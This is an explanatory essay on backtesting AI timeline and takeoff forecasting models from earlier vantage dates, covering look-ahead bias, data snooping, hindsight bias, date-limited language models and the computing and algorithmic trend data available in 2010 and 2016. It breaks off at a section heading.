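# Hindcasting AI timeline and takeoff models from earlier vantage points

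## What it means to run an AI forecasting model from an earlier date

To hindcast is to run a forecasting model using only the information available at some earlier date, then compare its output with what happened afterwards. Economists and technology researchers test growth models and cost trends this way, sometimes calling it backtesting or pastcasting. A typical example in AI forecasting uses a model that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted in 2020. It put the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, at around 2050. The model did not exist in 2010, but computation already had a price and a price trend, so a researcher can put the 2010 numbers into the 2020 equations and see what date the model would have given.

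People care about such exercises because models like Cotra's inform decisions now, but their headline dates are too far off to check before those decisions are made. Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on the model, that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report and had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's model or its best-known successor.

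The vantage date is the past date from which the forecaster runs the model, using only information available by then. Error from using later information is called look-ahead bias. Vintage data are the data people could get on the vantage date, as they stood then. They are easy to confuse with a retrospective series, which covers the same years but was assembled later. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies. Most of their series come from a Santa Fe Institute database compiled later from old literature, so a forecaster in 1975 could not have used it. They also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, which nobody in 1975 could have known. This probably does little harm to their test of a forecasting rule, and they report that the basic results barely depend on what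 they include. But using later information in this way would matter a good deal for a claim about what a person in 1975 would have predicted.

A forecasting model consists of inputs, which are numbers such as a growth rate of 30% a year, and a structure, which is the choice of variables and the equations that join them. The decision to treat growth as exponential, or to count computation at all, belongs to the structure. A simple way to find the source of an error is to give the model the true value of one input and run it again. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) does something similar for technology costs. It forecasts them from cumulative production while taking future production as known, so the remaining error cannot come from a bad production forecast. Alexander reasons similarly about Cotra's model in a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*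 (2026), and concludes that the structure held up and that one badly chosen input caused most of the error.

### Three kinds of model

A compute-anchored model dates an AI milestone by when enough computation for it becomes affordable. It measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Modern AI systems are trained by repeatedly making a guess, receiving the right answer, and slightly adjusting their internal settings. The total number of operations this takes is the system's training compute, which was about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* simplifies Cotra's model to a comparison between the cost of training and the budgets of AI companies. Training a system ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months of thought per attempt would have cost something like a million trillion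 dollars in 2021. That cost falls every year while budgets rise, and the forecast is the year in which budgets cover the cost. Epoch AI's summary of the model, *grokking bioanchors*, makes the same comparison in terms of how much compute is required and how much is affordable. Estimates of the requirement run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on what a brain computes in its first 32 years, to about 10⁴¹, based on everything that nervous systems have computed over the course of evolution. Affordability depends on hardware prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress.

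Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a fixed level of performance requires. Cotra's main source for it was a study of image recognition, in which the best system of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a network from 2012, to match AlexNet's own accuracy. Forecasters fold this into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference year

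With 2012 as the reference year, a project in 2019 that used ten times AlexNet's training compute had 10 × 44 = 440 times its effective compute. Multiplying the two factors is a debatable structural choice because it treats a better algorithm as interchangeable with a bigger computer. There is no obvious way to represent a new idea that achieves something older algorithms could not have achieved with any amount of compute.

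Benchmark extrapolation plots the best score on a fixed set of test problems against the date, fits a curve, and finds when the curve crosses a chosen level. It needs no estimate of how much computation intelligence requires. A recent version uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a trend that would reach week-long projects in the late 2020s. The method makes few assumptions but relies heavily on them. The trend must continue, and the benchmark must have room for higher scores. On MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, the leading score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% scored by human experts, which left little room for further gains.

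A takeoff model describes how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop to Cotra's framework. AI systems take over a share of research tasks, which speeds up research. The resulting better algorithms and cheaper chips raise effective compute, which lets AI take over a larger share. The inputs include how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, and the output is a distribution over takeoff speeds. According to Alexander, this addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Before the 2020s, AI did almost none of its own research, so the feedback loop has little effect in a model run from 2010, and comparing the results with 2020 mostly tests the underlying compute trends.

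### How to run one

Running a model from an earlier date differs from scoring a forecast that someone made at the time. In 1995, the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict, correctly, that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites this as an exception among mostly ineffective attempts. Forecasts made at the time are free of hindsight in a way no hindcast can quite match, but they are scarce and many are loose guesses. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing the early decades of AI prediction, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1962 expected an explosion of machine-driven progress in 1978 and by 1970 expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. These dates have no equations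 behind them that anyone could rerun with a corrected input. With a model, one can at least list the inputs. When Muehlhauser tried instead to work out what he himself would have believed at the time, he could not say with confidence whether the critics of early optimism would have persuaded him.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the vantage date. Where it falls matters. The growth in the size of training runs sped up around 2010, as Alexander notes, so for Cotra in 2020 the faster growth was already in the data. A forecaster standing in 2010 would have had only the slower trend to extend.
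2. Freeze the inputs at values that a person could have obtained on that date. If no vintage data survive, a retrospective series can stand in, provided the write-up admits it.
3. Freeze the structure before looking at any output. Otherwise the exercise turns into data snooping, in which someone tries many versions and reports the one that fits.
4. Choose an outcome that has since become known and that anyone can check.
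5. Run the model forward to the date of that outcome.
6. Score the difference.

Running a 2020 model from 2010 does not fully follow the third step, because the model's structure dates from 2020. Cotra chose to model AI as the training of one very large neural network after a decade in which larger neural networks had worked. Few people would have made that choice in 2010. A good result would therefore show that the equations fit the decade, which is weaker evidence than showing that someone in 2010 would have predicted what happened.

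Farmer and Lafond carried out these steps on a large scale. Their rule assumes that a technology's cost will keep changing at its average yearly rate over the past five years. They apply the rule at a given year, compare the forecasts with every later year on record, then move the vantage date forward by one year and repeat, which gives 8,212 possible forecasts. They prefer testing against later years to measuring how well a curve fits the complete data, because a flexible enough curve can fit any data used to build it. Good hindcasts may still not mean good forecasts. *FinForesight* (2026), on AI systems that make financial forecasts, describes it as still unclear whether tests on reconstructed evidence reliably reflect live performance.

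### Outcomes that someone can check

The natural way to score a model that predicts when human-level AI will arrive is to compare its prediction with the actual date, but that isn't possible yet because the event hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecaster can have a track record on a single event that is still in the future. Current opinion is a poor substitute because it is itself a forecast. Alexander remarks that Davidson's model with updated growth rates gives 2030, in line with current opinion, but both could be wrong.

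Hindcasts therefore use intermediate outcomes, such as the training compute of the largest model in 2020 or the year in which a system first reached a given benchmark score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, following Allan Dafoe, want a target to be objective and unambiguous, likely in the near term, and informative about progress that decision makers care about. They also asked a panel of experts to rate research questions on AI forecasting. The question of how best to validate forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether near-term progress can validate a long-term forecast at all.

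A good hindcast score may not show that a compute-anchored model can predict when human-level AI will arrive. Scoring a 2010 run against training compute in 2020 tests only the model's forecast of how much compute developers can afford, not its estimate of how much human-level AI needs. The model could predict 2020 compute exactly and still be wrong about that requirement by ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion).

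### Measuring a miss

Forecast error is measured in years if the outcome is a date, but orders of magnitude are more convenient if it is a quantity such as training compute. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 assumes fourfold annual growth and the actual rate is sixfold. After one year, the forecast is a third too low. After ten years, forecast growth is a factor of 4¹⁰, about 1 million, while actual growth is a factor of 6¹⁰, about 60 million. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 58, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. It is also about three years late, because it reaches 60 million after 12.9 years instead of 10.

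Farmer and Lafond give the general form. In logarithms, the error of a forecast τ years ahead is

error = τ × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + the sum of τ yearly shocks

In the example, the growth-rate part is 10 × (log₁₀ 6 − log₁₀ 4) = 1.76. Independent shocks partly cancel one another, whereas a wrong growth rate adds error in the same direction every year. In their formula for the expected squared error, the contribution from shocks is proportional to the forecast horizon τ, and the contribution from the misjudged growth rate is proportional to τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. A forecaster who extends a trend from five years of data for ten years should therefore expect the wrong growth rate to contribute twice as much squared error as all the shocks together. This assumes that the true trend never changes. For AI, the gap between the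 assumed and actual growth rates was much wider than the example's 4 and 6. By the figures Alexander reports, Cotra's and Davidson's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over a decade, that difference would compound to a shortfall of about 54,000 times.

Whether a miss is large also depends on what a naive forecaster would have managed. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) imagines an economist in 1960 who uses growth rates from the 1950s to forecast those of 2000 to 2010, and scores the result as

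skill = 1 − |error of the model| / |error of assuming that past rates persist|

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than the naive assumption scores 0. A negative score means the model's extra equations made its forecast worse than the naive one. This test is demanding for AI forecasting models because the naive assumption, a straight line on a logarithmic chart, is sometimes quite good.

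Models that output probabilities should also be judged by the probability they gave to what happened. Epoch AI lists the probability of transformative AI in Cotra's model as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. If it arrived in 2029, the model's median of 2052 would be 23 years off, but the 8% would be a fairer basis for judging the model because it reflects the uncertainty Cotra declared. A rival model that had put 40% on arrival before 2030 would have given the outcome five times the probability. Real forecasts of AI benchmarks have done badly on this measure. Sarma and colleagues report that in a contest Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, results on tests such as the mathematics benchmark MATH landed in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had thought likely. A single result in the tail can be bad luck, which Farmer and Lafond could average out over thousands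 of forecasts across 53 technologies. An AI hindcast has only a handful of outcomes, and the same surge in computation lies behind most of them, so several misses in the same direction may be little more informative than one.

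## How hindsight gets into the inputs

Anyone who runs a forecasting model today from a 2010 vantage point already knows that large neural networks worked and roughly how much computation they took. Freezing the inputs at their 2010 values keeps out some of this knowledge. The rest gets in through decisions that do not look like inputs, such as which trend to extend and which event to score. This look-ahead bias is hard to spot because every number in the model can still date from 2010 or earlier.

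### Where the outcome leaks in

The most obvious way to let hindsight in is to give a parameter a value that was measured later. For example, one study found that the efficiency of image recognition improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Using that rate in a run from 2012 would introduce hindsight, because the study measured progress since AlexNet, which was new that year.

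Hindsight is harder to catch when it comes from revised data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Someone who tests a trading rule on 1999 data may therefore be using numbers that no trader had in 1999. The equivalent mistake in AI is to treat a retrospective series on the training compute of 1990s systems as data that forecasters had in 2000.

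Choosing which trend to extend introduces hindsight even when the data are genuine. A forecaster in 2010 could have extended chip prices, supercomputer speeds, chess ratings or the number of AI papers. Few had a reason to prefer the amount of computation used to train neural networks, which now seems the natural choice because it tracked the progress that followed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed years early, but the human-level AI he expected with it did not arrive.

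Hindsight can also enter more subtly, through a model's structure. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy characters cannot understand how Moravec overlooked something as obvious as the computation needed for training. Current compute-anchored models assume a separate training phase that uses vastly more computation than running the finished system once, but the need for this became obvious only after deep learning. In 1988 a chess programmer wrote a search procedure and ran it, and nobody could train neural networks more than a few layers deep. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because programmers had no standard way to get better results by putting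 more computation into a single model. A model run from 1988 with a variable for training computation therefore contains a discovery of the 2000s, whatever value the variable is given.

A hindcast needs milestones with known dates, so modellers choose from those that AI has already reached, and this hides forecasts that came too early. Suppose a model run from a 2010 vantage point predicts champion-level Go for 2018 and a robot that can do any household chore for 2015. The modeller can score Go, because AI reached that level in 2016, but may leave out the robot because it still has no date, although it is the much worse miss. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and is ready to grade the answer. The answer must be yes, since nobody could confirm a no until 2040. They found that a forecaster could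 deduce answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. They would admit only questions for which someone could confirm any possible answer by now, which allows "Did this happen by 2020?" but rules out "In what year will this happen?"

People also forget benchmarks and systems that had little later influence. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so questions built from news reports rarely cover its revenue next quarter, which would be zero. Similarly, histories of image recognition focus on the work that led to AlexNet, so a modeller who uses them to list the important systems of 2010 will include too many neural networks and too few of the rival methods that most researchers used at the time.

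### Searching many trends

A modeller can also make each of these choices more than once, which is how data snooping arises. If each of N independent candidate trends fits the known outcome by luck with probability p, then all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 20 independent trials has a 5% chance of fitting by luck, at least one will fit about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Four trends with five possible starting years each already make 20 combinations, and a choice of three milestones makes 60, for which the formula gives about 95%. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring starting years produce similar curves, so the trials are not independent. AI trends probably overlap more than most, since growth in computation drives so many of them. This overlap reduces the effective number of trials, but usually not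 to one.

Traders met this problem early because they can easily run thousands of backtests of trading rules on past prices. They usually score a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns fluctuate. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) summarises the main statistical defences, beginning with Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000. White's test resamples the price history many times, works out how well the best rule would do in each resample if none had any real advantage, and compares the actual best rule's performance with those results. In 2005 Peter Hansen made the test better at recognising a rule that really works.

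The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published in 2014, uses a formula instead. A strategy has to beat the score that the best of N trials without any skill would reach on average, which is approximately

bar = standard error × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72N))]

Here z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For 20 trials the bar is 1.9 standard errors, close to the usual textbook threshold for statistical significance in a single trial. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies the formula with N = 545, the number of entries in a ledger of everything tried during the research, including tests that did not involve a Sharpe ratio. That puts the bar at 3.1 standard errors, which with 139 days of data is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, far above what any of the strategies achieved. After further exploration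 the ledger had 1,620 entries, which raises the bar to about 3.4 standard errors.

*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) reports Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu's finding that the correction greatly reduces modest Sharpe ratios but has little effect on very high ones. By the same logic, a trend that closely matches thirty years of AI data might survive the correction for a wide search, while a rough match over five years would not survive it for even a small one.

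In *The Validation Crisis*, Kacper Saks (2026), an engineer who builds trading systems, tried applying these tests to AI forecasts and found the fit awkward. The formulas assume a long series of independent returns from a process that does not change, and AI progress provides no such series. Forecasters also rarely disclose how many versions they tried. Saks counts about seventy parameters in Davidson's takeoff model, which makes 2,415 pairs that someone could adjust together. Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that deflation would widen the interval around one well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the factor was 1.285. Because the method is Saks's own adaptation, this number is poor evidence of how badly AI forecasts overfit, though Saks deserves credit for writing down a prediction that could fail and reporting that it did.

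### Knowing the answer

Counting trials doesn't correct for a modeller who tried only one trend because they knew from the start that it would fit. Psychologists have studied this problem directly. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975), students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, and for three of those groups the reported outcome was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

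Students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an outcome also changed how relevant they considered the evidence. According to the description, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of that sentence at 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

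The shift in relevance is probably the bigger danger for a hindcast. Someone who knows that neural networks succeeded will notice the early signs that larger networks performed better and overlook the reasons people had for doubting it. Fischhoff concedes that changing one's mind after learning an outcome is not an error in itself, since someone who has seen several similar wars can properly learn from another. The success of deep learning is likewise good evidence about how AI works, but it should not inform a claim about what a forecaster would have said in 2010.

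The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One from 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two smaller ones from 2024 and 2025 are listed as failures. A modeller therefore cannot correct for hindsight simply by subtracting ten percentage points.

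### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's dialogue contains the best-known argument against trusting hindcasts of AI models. He writes that with hindsight one can look over "a thousand possible trends" and find rules that events followed on schedule, although nobody singled out those rules at the time. He expects that in 2040 somebody will show that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but he says nobody can tell now which trend it will be. He also suspects that many forecasting methods have informal parameters. For example, a rule that a coin always lands heads on certain occasions can look excellent if its user picks the occasions after seeing how the coin landed.

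The data-snooping formula shows roughly how strong this objection is. If each of a thousand independent trends has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Now suppose that a sound trend always fits and an unsound one fits 5% of the time. If a forecaster named the trend beforehand, a fit favours soundness by 20 to 1. If a modeller searched 20 trends and found one that fitted, the fit favours there being a sound trend among them by only 1 to 0.64, or about 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence.

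This objection does not show that any particular fit was luck. Yudkowsky admits that he may not understand how to operate Open Philanthropy's method. Where the imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue would explain why its model reproduces the past so well, he leaves a gap and notes that he cannot predict what they would say. His opponents also use the argument against him. He thinks engineers find more efficient methods than biology did, so they say he should have told Moravec in 1988 to expect human-level AI before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this some weight but replies that the right answer in 1988 would have been "I don't know". Some people also picked the right trend in advance, as Russell and Norvig did when they extrapolated the ratings of chess programs. The objection is therefore best read as putting the burden of proof on the modeller.

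To pass this test, a modeller would need more than data that existed at the vantage date. They would need a document from that date in which someone names the trend and says that it determines when AI arrives. Compute-anchored models can partly pass, because Moravec had argued in print in 1988 that the arrival of AI depends on the price of computation. But he was pricing the computation a brain uses while it runs, and there is no comparable source from that time for the more specific idea that the cost of training one huge network sets the date.

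The modeller would also have to remove the informal parameters by writing the rule so exactly that a stranger with the same vintage data gets the same date. A list of the other trends that a forecaster might reasonably have chosen on that day, with their results, would supply the missing N. It would help, too, if the method could have failed in a recognisable way. In the dialogue, for example, Yudkowsky cites Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and the imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that its method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years as well. Platt's rule gives 2040 when applied in 2010. If a run from 2010 gives 2050 without adjustment, the method is at least doing something other than adding thirty to the current year, though 2050 may still be wrong.

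### Safeguards

Using only sources dated before the vantage date does not reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and restricted Google results to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. A language model forecasting the answers had a Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, of 0.108 with badly leaking pages and 0.242 with clean ones. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The share of pages with later information was 27% for questions from 2025 and 46% for those from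 2021, so it would probably be higher still in a search for pages from 2010.

Printed books and journals avoid this problem, but a modeller still has to find them, and search engines rank old pages by what matters now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which the pandemic made famous a year later. Hindsight also affects a modeller who starts from the 2010 papers that people still cite. Reading a whole year's conference proceedings would be safer but slow.

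Writing the rules down before looking at results limits a modeller to one attempt, but hindsight can still shape that attempt, since any modeller today knows roughly how the 2010s went. Historians have an advantage because some archives are still closed. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians publish predictions of what a closed archive contains and check them when it opens. The closest equivalent in AI is to predict a measurement nobody has taken yet, such as an old system's score on a newer benchmark.

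Running the model from several vantage dates makes a lucky fit less likely. If a trend has a 5% chance of fitting by luck at each of three independent dates, it has a 0.0125% chance of fitting at all three. Among a thousand such trends, the chance that at least one fits at all three dates is 12%, compared with near certainty for a single date. In practice the dates are not independent. For example, runs from 2010 and 2016 that are both scored in 2020 share four years of outcomes. Extra dates also don't correct for a model structure chosen with hindsight, because the modeller uses the same structure in every run.

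Reporting every version tried takes little effort and would at least make the corrections from finance possible. But it is hard to say what counts as a version. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes the difficulty of knowing which of an analyst's looks at the data are tests. If a modeller rejects a trend after glancing at a chart, that is a trial, but nobody records it. A modeller's log also leaves out trials by other people. If twenty people each try one trend and only the one with a good fit publishes, that person can truthfully report a single attempt.

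The most thorough solution is to use a modeller who does not know the outcome. Gill and colleagues suggest tournaments in which historians predict the contents of documents that only the organisers have read. But anyone who could build an AI forecasting model already knows about deep learning. Organisers could remove the labels from old data series and ask people to extend the curves, but this would test only the extrapolation, because someone else would already have chosen the curves.

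### Language models that stop at a date

A language model trained only on text from before the vantage date could in principle take the place of the ignorant modeller, but an ordinary model cannot do so by pretending not to know what came later. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to disregard what they knew from after a certain date. A 52% gap remained between their performance and that of models that really did not know. The gap persisted even when the models' written reasoning mentioned nothing later than the date, and models optimised for reasoning were worse at feigning ignorance. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says such failures occur because language models cannot reliably judge the date of what they know.

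Developers' published cutoff dates are not reliable either. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked it about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that autumn, it gave no details. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They add that the date may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

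Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve for *DatedGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them, since a page copied in 2015 may have been written earlier but not later. Models with much earlier cutoffs have to rely on library scans and catalogues, where leaks of later information are common. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model limited to text from before 1931 that nevertheless has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the text for anachronisms, but misdated documents and old books with modern introductions can slip through. A modern model also graded talkie's answers during its later training, and one version ended up writing in numbered lists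 like those in web articles.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated journal volumes. The library catalogue can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. The same error in a collection meant to end in 2010 could let in years of later papers on deep learning.

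A model with a poor memory will have a low leak rate even if its training text included later events. On the looser of two marking schemes, a version of the 1913 model recalled 0.6% of events after its cutoff, but it recalled only 20.3% of those before it. Guessing, on the other hand, can make leakage look larger than it is. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at the time. Models that could not have learned the answer in training still scored up to 0.64, where chance is 0.5, because some eras have more growth than others. An auditor should therefore compare a suspect model with one that could not have learned the answer, rather than with chance.

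How much leaked knowledge improves a forecast seems to depend on the task. Yan and colleagues found that later training data significantly improved a model's predictions of stock returns from news headlines. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reported a modest bias in a similar test. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), forecasting models trained on later data did worse than date-limited ones in 56 of 65 combinations of market and model. Stock returns are noisy, and vague familiarity with later years may help little in predicting them. Leaked knowledge would help an AI hindcast more, because a single fact, that large neural networks worked, would settle most of the question.

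Existing date-limited models are too weak to choose a forecasting method. Luo and colleagues mention model families with yearly cutoffs going back to 2000, which would cover a vantage date of 2010, but the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The DatedGPT model with a 2013 cutoff scored 23.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

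## What trend data existed in 2010 and in 2016

No language model can yet stand in for a forecaster of 2010, so a modeller has to work out by hand what that forecaster could have read. For a compute-anchored model, that means looking up the data then available on computer prices, training spending, algorithmic progress and the brain's computation. The vantage dates here are the end of 2010, almost two years before AlexNet, and the end of 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Good data on computer prices existed at both dates. Nobody seems to have published a series on AI training compute by either date, although forecasters now treat such a series as basic.

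### The price of computing

The fullest source in 2010 was *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus. It compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus rated the oldest machines by how fast they added and the newest by their speed on sets of demanding programs, then linked the ratings into a single series. By his growth rates, computation became ten times cheaper about every six years between 1945 and 1980, and every 3.6 years after that.

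A forecaster could also have used *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of calculations per second per $1,000. Its data come from sources such as online computer timelines and a 1996 magazine article. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulating brains also includes price trends. They found that instructions per dollar improved tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per dollar every 7.7 years, according to *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a page by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI.

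Some of these sources agree partly because they share data. Nordhaus took many of his figures from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Many of the figures in a series that Muehlhauser and a colleague extended to 2014 also come indirectly from that book.

AI Impacts compared the various series in March 2015 and found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. That rate would have been the natural input at the end of 2016. The page, last updated in June 2022, now also gives a much slower recent rate, a tenfold fall in price every 10 to 16 years, based on data for about 2011 to 2017. Using the slower rate in a 2016 run would bring in later information, even though the page is dated 2015.

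A forecaster in 2016 could probably have found the slowdown with some work. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, which suggests that the slow rate had set in by 2011. The evidence was in Wikipedia's figures for graphics chips and in scores from the Passmark benchmark. The famous long-run charts would not have helped. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* explains that a chart spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude looks fine even if each point is only accurate to within three, but that much noise can hide several years of progress.

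Most of the slowdown came after 2010. A forecaster in 2010 who extended Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995 would have expected prices to fall about 440-fold over the next decade. At the slower rate of a tenfold fall every twelve years, they would have fallen only about sevenfold. The forecast would therefore have been too high by nearly two orders of magnitude, though the comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different measures of performance. Nordhaus's own data showed that slower declines were possible, since at the 1975 to 1985 rate a tenfold fall would have taken almost eleven years.

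### Estimates of the brain's computation

By 2010 about a dozen people had published estimates of how many operations a brain performs each second, most by multiplying a few numbers together. In 1999 Kurzweil took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, assumed 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Robert Freitas had used the same method in 1996 with 10 billion neurons firing ten times a second, and got 10¹⁴. Bostrom's 1998 estimate was 10¹⁷. Moravec instead estimated how much computation a machine needs to do what the retina does, scaled this up to the whole brain, and by 1999 had arrived at about 10¹⁴. One 2006 estimate reached 10²⁸ by counting protein structures inside neurons as computing elements.

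Even without that outlier, choosing 10¹⁷ rather than 10¹⁴ makes the forecast date 12 years later if computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, and 36 years later if that takes twelve years. The range does not seem to have narrowed by 2016, and Open Philanthropy's long report on the question, by Joseph Carlsmith, only came out in September 2020. All these figures also leave out the computation needed for training.

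### Algorithmic progress

In 2010 a forecaster could find strong claims about progress in algorithms but few measurements of it. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a report that year by the US President's science advisers, who wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The evidence in circulation resembled an example the mathematician Martin Grötschel gave in a 2009 talk, a production-planning problem that became roughly twice as fast to solve every year from 1988 to 2003. He very likely picked it because the speed-up was so large.

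*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) was the first broad attempt to measure how fast algorithms improve. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, released it on 2 August 2013 (MIRI 2013), so it was available in 2016 but not in 2010. Grace gathered records from satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and roughly half the gain came from hardware. In the fields where she could compare the two, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

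Satisfiability solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions, where the organisers set the problems before anyone knew the results. Progress was much faster in retrospective surveys, which used problems chosen afterwards. To guard against selection bias, Grace advised readers to trust competitions over retrospective analyses and to treat many of the estimates as optimistic.

For machine learning, the field that mattered most, Grace had only accuracy scores, which measure how well systems performed but not how much less computation a newer system needed to match an older one. The experts she quotes also gave different impressions of progress. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought vision and language software tended to plateau well below human ability, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, described the computer vision community as stunned by AlexNet.

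Grace's overall result would have given a forecaster a fairly accurate estimate of algorithmic progress. If hardware improved 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold every four years, then algorithmic gains half to fully as large on a logarithmic scale would be 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The rate that researchers later measured for image recognition, 1.7-fold, falls within that range. But a forecaster using the figure in 2016 had to assume that neural networks would improve as chess programs had, and Grace's data gave little reason to think so. No better source had replaced it by then. AI Impacts still displayed her findings in 2017, with a note that nobody had updated them since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had recently sped up.

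### How researchers reconstructed training compute

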